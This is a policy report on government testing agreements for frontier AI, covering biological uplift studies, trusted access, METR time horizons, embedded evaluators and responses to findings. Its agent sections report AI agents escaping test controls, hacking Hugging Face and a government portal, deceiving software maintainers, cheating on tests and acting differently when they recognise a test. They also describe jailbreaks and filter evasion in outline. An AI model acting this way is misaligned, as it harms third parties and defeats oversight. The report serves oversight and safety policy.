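The novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test of practical virology they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the novices' lead over them less impressive. The one set without a gain was a long virology design problem for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. That suggests much of the models' value lay in finding the right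 information.

On several of the tests, models working alone outscored the novices who used them. The novices hadn't learned when to trust the models, so the study may understate what more practised users could achieve.

These models had their safeguards on, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered the participants, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This result counts against relying on refusals, though it is weaker evidence than a direct test, because participants may have met no refusals or not mentioned the ones they met.

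The same paper suggests that a plausible but wrong answer might deter a malicious user better than an open refusal would. If a developer adopted that idea, government testers using the public version could mistake deliberately wrong answers for a lack of capability. An agreement should require the developer to disclose any such safeguard and to supply a version without it.

### The developers' own judgements

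Developers must decide before each release, usually without a laboratory trial. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for the newest version of its restricted life-sciences model, lists eight biological and chemical tests. Their titles suggest that most consist of questions about protocols and troubleshooting or predictions about proteins and viruses, and that none is a trial with human beginners. The addendum also covers the model's usefulness in medicinal chemistry and genomics, so a government that reads it learns about both the benefits and the dangers.

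Such tests can show that a model knows enough to help somebody. The developer then has to judge whether a real person could use the help, and how much help counts as meaningful. A cautious company will assume the worst and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic did something like this in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, its own trials found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to a stricter safety category for Claude Opus 4. Models from that series were also used in the laboratory trial, where AI made no clear difference to the main outcome.

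Anthropic's decision is consistent with the trial's result. Planning how to acquire a weapon mostly requires information, which language models supply well, but growing cells takes practice, and a person can fail at it despite perfect instructions. Earlier uplift trials were also small, often with only eight to ten participants. A company deciding on safeguards doesn't need the certainty that a scientific journal would expect.

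Comparing one company's judgement with another's is even harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that European rules leave them considerable discretion over all three. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, which a negotiator can ask for without waiting for the EU to require it.

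### What a negotiator can rest on this evidence

Together, the two studies support the claim that by mid-2025 AI could give beginners much better answers to difficult biological questions, but there was no good evidence that it made them much better at completing a long piece of laboratory work. Neither study shows what the models of late 2026 can do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because biology-specific models have since improved and people are getting better at using AI. Their study also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

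A developer therefore can't cite the trial as proof that its new model is safe, and an official can't cite the computer-based study as proof that anyone with a chatbot can make a weapon. What they can do is agree beforehand how they will treat an uncertain result. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, with its interval from 0.74 to 2.62, shows how much depends on this:

| Extra access begins if | Would this result trigger it? |
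|---|---|
| The whole interval lies above 1 | No, because it starts at 0.74 |
| The best estimate is above 1.25 | Yes, at 1.42 |
| Testers can't rule out a doubling of success | Yes, because it reaches 2.62 |
| Testers can't rule out a tripling of success | No, because it stops short of 3 |

The top rule requires the government to prove the danger, so a small trial will nearly always favour the developer. Under the two bottom rules a small trial favours the government, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one. This incentive is sensible when the only consequence is further testing, but it would be harder to defend if an inconclusive trial could keep a useful medical tool off the market.

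Laboratory trials are also too slow for pre-release review. The 2025 trial's laboratory work took eight weeks, nearly twice the 30 days that the June order allows, and the paper appeared almost six months after the work ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during those eight weeks. A pre-release review in biology must therefore rely on computer-based tests, which take hours or days. Laboratory trials can run separately, perhaps once a year, to check how well those tests predict what people can do. Developers could share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the 2025 trial but had no authority over its design.

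Governments are already buying tests of this kind. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, after an earlier award from CAISI. Using the same supplier on both sides of the Atlantic should make results easier to compare, but both governments could miss whatever SecureBio overlooks. SecureBio's researchers also helped to write the computer-based study described above.

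### Who may see the result

A result in biology can itself be dangerous. The overall success rate helps policymakers and is of almost no use to an attacker, but a record of which step the novices failed at, and which model output got one of them past it, would help both. Hong and colleagues' trial had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which weighed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. Zhang and colleagues published combined results and left out operational detail.

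Neither arrangement settles who should be cleared in a government test, where the parties have less reason to publish and more to hide. A workable agreement could separate the result into parts:

- The testing body publishes the overall uplift, the number and type of participants, and the baseline.
- The developer's cleared safety staff also receive the failures of particular safeguards, so that they can repair them.
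- Only named people on each side read the full transcripts and the list of dangerous tasks.

Before testing starts, the developer's safety staff need clearance to see the results. Clearances can take months, and without them a government that finds a serious weakness in a model may not be allowed to tell anyone at the company. The agreement should also say whether health agencies may see the results, since they would have to prepare for an outbreak but often have no part in testing AI.

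### Trusted access for biologists

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker is routine for vaccine researchers. AI developers therefore let selected biologists use models, or versions of models, that the public can't have. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic weapons, proposes tiers of access in which the controls would depend on how risky a tool is. It also offers criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and ways to verify them. Managed access also lets somebody oversee how people use a tool after they receive it.

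Such access can spread quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind for selected users in April 2026. It extended access to vetted developers and US government partners on 29 May (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*) and opened sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories on 15 October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Google DeepMind also has a programme, which by its own count includes more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

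Under Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI pays for outside teams to use its life sciences model to build tools for detecting outbreaks, screening DNA orders or developing vaccines. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated groups can apply, as can small and medium-sized teams with a clear public purpose. Government agencies get access to the model for early warning, diagnostics and planning. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI briefed the White House on the plan, and that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining the model with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures.

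Livermore is part of the Energy Department, which is a member of the TRAINS Taskforce. Livermore's scientists will learn a good deal about what the model can do, and they could share this with the government's testers if the terms of their access allow it. An agency that signs up for a model should therefore make sure it keeps the right to report what it finds.

According to GovAI's October report, developers have mostly evaluated the biological risks of their standard products, while trusted-access programmes "receive less consistent attention". Testing the standard product isn't enough to assess trusted access, because a trusted user may get fewer refusals, have better tools and know far more biology. The laboratory trial's evidence from novices hardly applies to such users. GovAI lists evaluating trusted access among its five priorities, along with monitoring and incident reporting after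 release.

Vetting reduces the risk from strangers, but an attacker can still steal an approved scientist's account, and an approved scientist can still make a mistake. For the most capable models, GovAI's August report recommends requiring biosafety certification for access. Small laboratories would find certification hardest to afford, and some might turn to an open model with no conditions, so certification would need to be cheap and quick. An access agreement could also require the developer to test the exact version that trusted users receive, record its use, and be able to withdraw a user's access the same day.

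### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the sums in euros, but they are in pounds.

Most of the companies' share isn't cash. The St Kitts Nevis Observer published a detailed account, written in the government's voice, of what each of them will provide:

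| Contributor | Commitment |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million of funding |
| OpenAI | Credits worth £100 million for compute and models; the Lab also gets trusted access, under Rosalind Biodefense, to the strongest OpenAI models for its work |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models |
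| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

A model credit lets its holder use a model up to a certain price. It probably costs the developer less than its face value, because the price normally includes a margin over the cost of running the chips. Its worth to the Lab depends on terms that the announcement leaves out, such as whether credits expire or cover future models, and what happens when prices change. £100 million in credits buys twice as much work if the price of a model halves, but only a third as much if scientists need a new model that costs three times as much. A government that accepts credits should get these terms in writing and shouldn't count credits as money, since the Lab can't use them to pay technicians.

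The Lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and will be open to philanthropic funding. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and with the medicines regulator on preparing for emergencies and regulating AI-designed medicines. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that further details of its remit and operations had not yet emerged. The wider package includes another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, and £120 million more for UK AISI.

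Under the American testing agreements, officials examine a model and return their findings. In Britain, a publicly funded laboratory will also use restricted models on the country's own problems. This gives the government a reason to want the capability as well as to fear it. It also provides evidence that a test can't, because scientists who spend months using a model for real research will find out where it helps and where it fails. GovAI says developers have neglected this situation, in which experts work with trusted access.

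That evidence will reach the government's testers only if somebody arranges it. The published commitments cover access to models, but they do not guarantee access before release, set a capability threshold or require findings to be passed to UK AISI. The Lab's stated purpose is defence against disease, so its staff may see testing as someone else's job. It would be enough to add a short clause allowing the Lab's scientists to report unexpected abilities to UK AISI without asking the developer first.

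Dependence on the companies is a more serious problem. A laboratory that relies on two developers' models has a reason not to embarrass either. The personal ties are also close. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, had been the prime minister's AI adviser. Keeping the Lab separate from UK AISI offers some protection, because AISI's testers don't need the Lab's credits. Four companies also contribute, so Britain could move some of its work if one withdrew, though moving a research project to another model takes time.

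### American instruments for biology

The United States has done less to formalize government access to AI models for biological capabilities than for hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) both tie the June order to cybersecurity, and the order doesn't cover a model for its biological capabilities alone.

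On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment in areas that include biosecurity and chemical threats. They also accept audits and outside evaluations. But the accord is voluntary and relies on what the president called "self-policing". The June order sets a government threshold for hacking capabilities and a period in which officials may have the model, but the accord sets neither for biology.

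CAISI's general agreements come closer in practice, because they let it test any major new model for biological risks, and it has paid for such tests. They contain no published biological threshold, so for now a negotiator who wants a biological trigger in an American agreement has to draft one. An unpublished threshold may exist in those agreements or in the framework that the White House has withheld. On 4 October the president announced a new Super Intelligence Force. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so a proposal on biology could come by early February 2027.

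### Triggers agreed in advance

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that officials should decide before a crisis what evidence will make them act. In 2023 he learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of a possible pandemic. The data didn't show it, so he advised against alerting President Biden. The rule protected the government from both overreacting and waiting too long.

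Panjabi thinks AI policy lacks such rules, and he criticises the September accord for letting companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes three triggers, each with its own response:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
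| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs one through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines |

He is right to look for evidence that people can do something new in the physical world with a model's help, because a model that answers an alarming question may add nothing to what people could find in a library. GovAI similarly recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response.

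The pairs of triggers and responses need some work before they could go into an agreement, because two of the responses must already be in place for their triggers to be detected. Officials can't notice an AI-generated sequence among thousands of DNA orders unless someone is already tracing them, and independent testing before release is one of the main ways to learn what novices can do. These measures should be permanent, and if they reveal a problem, stronger steps should follow, such as tighter safeguards or a delayed release. Screening depends partly on Congress, where Panjabi says a bipartisan Senate bill had not moved since January.

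The parties also need to define "substantially" with a number. For example, they could agree to act if a laboratory trial couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. The 2025 trial would have met that condition, although its best estimate of the effect was modest and its main result showed no benefit. Parties who find that unreasonable could ask for a higher threshold or a larger trial. A larger trial would be harder to obtain, because the European code lets developers choose their own methods and neither the June order nor the September accord requires anyone to run a trial.

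## Access for agents that act on their own

An agent is an AI model that works on a task with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and chooses its own next steps. Agreements for chatbots are written on the assumption that the danger begins when someone outside the company reads an answer and acts on it. An agent with tools can take the harmful action itself, even while the developer is still training it or the company's own engineers are using it, long before a pre-release review begins. Testing an agent is also riskier than testing a chatbot, because the agent may act on systems outside the test.

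Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on a test of the finished model. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that outsiders have usually received the final version shortly before release. By then, a model with unintended goals could already have interfered with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that testers can't examine if they receive only the model, such as whether monitoring covers every copy in use. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies, but the incidents of summer 2026 support the conclusion.

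### Time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomy comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

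METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take humans less than ten minutes. Negotiators who write a horizon into an agreement therefore also have to state the success rate.

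They should also ask for results on individual tasks, because an average success rate can overstate how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have got an attacker through about two-thirds of those tasks at most. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, an attacker who ran the model five times would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

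METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, January 2026), so few tasks remain that the strongest models might fail.

Figures below 16 hours are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a 60% reduction or no reduction. Suppose an agreement gives officials access at eight hours and a model's measured horizon is 12 hours. A 30% correction would lower it to 8.4 hours, which still triggers access, but a 60% correction would lower it to 4.8 hours, which doesn't.

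The tasks come mainly from software work, and agents' ability at other work can be very different. In another January note, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that programs well may therefore be poor at the office work that a fraud would require.

Agents also cheat on tests, which makes their scores hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting a dishonest solution as a success overstates the skill the task tests, but counting it as a failure hides an ability to get around rules, which a government may care about more.

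A time horizon therefore works better as a reason to examine a model closely than as a precise line between safe and dangerous models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. At seven months per doubling, a developer whose best model has a quarter of the threshold horizon would reach the threshold in 14 months, so a threshold set at a fixed number of hours would soon cover ordinary models. An agreement could instead give the government access when testers can't show that a model's horizon is below the top of the reliable range. It should also allow enough time for testing, since METR needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation, and two weeks is about half of the 30 days in the June order.

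### Simulated networks and models that recognise a test

UK AISI measures autonomy by counting the steps an agent completes unaided in simulated networks such as "The Last Ones", but a low count can also come from a faulty test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in some runs in July 2026, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had been using a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Officials who receive a score should ask how many of the tasks the testers know to be solvable.

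Test results are also less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, because it tends to follow its rules more strictly and testers may underestimate what it would do elsewhere. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing something artificial in about 13% of automated scenarios.

Test results become less reliable the more often an agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 10% of tasks that it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. Testers will observe a rate of 8.7% if it recognises 13% of tests, but only 1% if it recognises 90%. Anthropic's figure includes only cases where the model showed visible signs of recognising a test, and a model could recognise one without showing any.

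An agent can also make the opposite mistake of taking a real system for part of an exercise, and may then do things it would otherwise refuse to do. UK AISI could not determine when its agents understood that their actions in July were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

An agreement can reduce both problems by giving testers the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark that the situation may be a test. METR received this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version of the model without the usual restrictions and a guide to setting up the tools. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary work inside the company would help more, because that work is not staged for testing.

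### Containment and liability during tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents reused material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and the figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave.

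Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of their isolated environment. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. The tests would have complied with an agreement that required only an isolated environment, so a useful containment clause also has to cover what agents can reach from inside that environment.

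The institute also had no system monitoring the evaluation itself. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. UK AISI now intends to require a specific justification for internet access, to monitor tests as they run so that it can block actions, and to check that the intended route to a solution works. An agreement could require those measures and name a person on each side with the authority to stop a test.

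A second outside tester reported incidents similar to the British laboratory's on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) attributed both testers' incidents to a combination of test settings, controls and the models' growing ability.

If there had been damage, UK AISI and the developers could have blamed each other. UK AISI chose to allow internet access and switch off the filters, but the developers built the models and supplied them for this kind of test. A reasonable starting point is that whoever controls the test environment pays for harm to outsiders, unless the developer knew about a relevant behaviour and didn't disclose it. A testing body may resist this because one large claim could exceed its annual budget, so the parties might agree on a maximum sum or on insurance. If they don't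 agree in advance who pays, the courts will decide afterwards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's suit against OpenAI includes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents.

### Access before internal deployment

The Hugging Face breach happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its own models with reduced safeguards. Agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly to find answers to their tasks. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review period that counts back from release would never have begun for it.

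Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A team at the company saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

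These events support giving officials access before internal deployment, which usually means before a company's staff start using a model in their own work. Even that might have been too late here, because the behaviour developed during training and led to the breach during a test. Starting access when the developer first gives a model tools in training would be safer.

A copy of the model is of limited value at that stage because training keeps changing it. Officials would learn more from the company's monitoring alerts, a list of the runs that aren't monitored, and the names of the people who can stop a run. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users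 get. OpenAI reached both conclusions knowing what had gone wrong, so monitoring may work less well against new kinds of behaviour.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. A government could put both rules into an agreement so that the company couldn't drop them without notice.

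Developers have good reasons to resist closer access. Training records reveal their most valuable methods, and a government that hacks other countries would get a dangerous tool sooner. CAISI, with $10 million a year, also couldn't follow every training run at five companies. An agreement limited to the largest runs, and to records rather than copies of the models, would answer some of these objections. Alternatively, independent evaluators could review the material and pass on only what officials need.

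### A deadline for telling affected governments

In June 2026 an agent entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. During that time officials had no reason to check what the agent had seen or changed, or to fix whatever weakness had let it in.

An organisation can notify others much faster once it knows its agents were involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and had told Hugging Face and the public by the next day. UK AISI contacted affected parties, including the platform its agents had used, within about a week of its alert.

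A clause could require a short first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report some weeks later. The 24 hours should start when the developer or tester has good reason to think that its agent entered a government system, because confirming it could take months. Companies will reasonably fear false alarms and leaks of unrepaired weaknesses, but a confidential notice to a named security contact would largely address both concerns.

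A deadline of this kind doesn't help with an intrusion that the company hasn't noticed. The duty to notify therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep records of their actions for at least several months, so that investigators can review them.

### What agreements and standards now contain

Little of this appears in the government agreements whose terms are public. None of the terms that Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, lists for CAISI's May agreements is specific to agents. The full texts are not public, so they may contain more. On the published terms, the position in early December 2026 is as follows:

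| Clause | Incident that supports it | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what an agent under test can reach, with live monitoring | UK AISI's runs | UK AISI and OpenAI have announced their own controls; CAISI's published terms contain none |
| Who pays for harm during a test | UK AISI's runs | Not in CAISI's published terms |
| Access during training or before internal deployment | Hugging Face | CAISI can test unreleased models, and developers may ask about models under development, but no published term requires access this early |
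| A deadline for telling an affected government | Medicare | Not in CAISI's published terms; California's SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents, but as a duty to the state |

The voluntary White House accord of September also asks for controls on unexpected system access.

CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to help organisations adopt agents securely and to make different companies' agents work together. CAISI has also asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. Edwards mentions a separate project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. This could help developers and officials run tests without revealing their secrets to each other.

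This work is about using and measuring agents, and it gives officials no right to examine one. But if CAISI published a standard for isolating and monitoring an agent under test, negotiators could cite it in an agreement instead of setting out every control. The centre has halted publication of its research, so it is hard to know when such a standard might appear.

### Embedded evaluators

Since September 2026, the companies have begun to give outsiders the early access that governments lack. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, see how staff use it, and check whether the company follows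 its own rules.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, though it thinks money from a common fund or from government would be better.

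Publication was the hardest point to settle. As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. An existing contract that Reuters saw lets a developer bar publication of confidential information. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

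Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work under much freer terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

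METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio is at the lowest level, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

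- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, during training, tests and internal use (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. The two also plan a test of the company's monitoring.
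- Transluce, another research organisation, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The best-documented terms at the two companies differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff:

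| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only with approved employees, unless Apollo first informs OpenAI |
| Use of what staff say | No special restriction announced | Needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof |
| Publication | No veto; removals only in set categories | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
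| Public explanation of limits | Yes | Yes |

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

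Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher has sued OpenAI, adds that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The published terms support much of this criticism, but they still improve on the August investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July in that investigation. The team had six days on site and so much material that it left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

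Access to staff matters because employees know which alarms their colleagues ignored, as the warnings in May show. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC article carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dispute may discourage others from speaking. An agreement could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions through an agreed channel.

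Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). But a bank examiner works for a regulator that has legal power over the bank, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and it could choose a different evaluator next year.

The announced terms also deal mostly with what evaluators may publish, which is of limited use to a government that needs to act quickly. If the OpenAI projects began when the company announced them, Transluce will finish in late December and Apollo in mid-March 2027, and their reports may come later. A government could ask for a clause that lets embedded evaluators tell its testing body immediately if an agent reaches an outside system or if they find that the company has switched off its monitoring.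 It could also help pay for the evaluators, or place a few of its own testers beside them. Company staff may speak less freely to evaluators who report to the government, so the clause should list the findings that evaluators may pass on and keep the rest of their conversations private.

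## Acting on what testing finds

Government testers who find something dangerous in a model can tell the developer. If that isn't enough, officials can ask for a fix or a delay, limit the release to trusted partners, require a licence, or force the developer to withdraw the model. The published terms of CAISI's agreements cover only feedback and voluntary improvements. But in June 2026 the US government imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models three days after their launch.

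| Response | What officials need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | A contact at the company who may hear the finding | Two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
| Ask for a fix | The developer's cooperation, and time to test again | OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 |
| Ask for a delay | The developer's consent | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Confine release to trusted partners | The developer's consent, or a licence requirement with exceptions | GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
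| Require a licence | Power under a statute, such as export control law | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 |
| Force withdrawal | A law that allows it, or a condition that the developer can't meet while the model is on sale | The same two models, as a result of the licence requirement |

### Weaknesses found and fixed in 2025

The mildest responses to test findings are the best documented publicly. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products, and what the companies had done about them.

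OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other tools on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then found that the flaws could be combined with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Since CAISI's first assessment understated the risk, an agreement should let testers revise a finding after they have reported it.

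UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for a wide range of forbidden requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The company responded to some by changing the product's software, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its filters. The institute then tested again. The teams met roughly once a week.

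OpenAI says that by the end of testing, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and that they triggered so many alerts that the company would probably have banned a real attacker. The testers also had help that no attacker would get, because OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans accounts.

US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways of disguising harmful material so that the filters missed it. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. It redesigned the whole structure of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar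 ones. It was still working on its response to another, which the testers had developed with an automated system.

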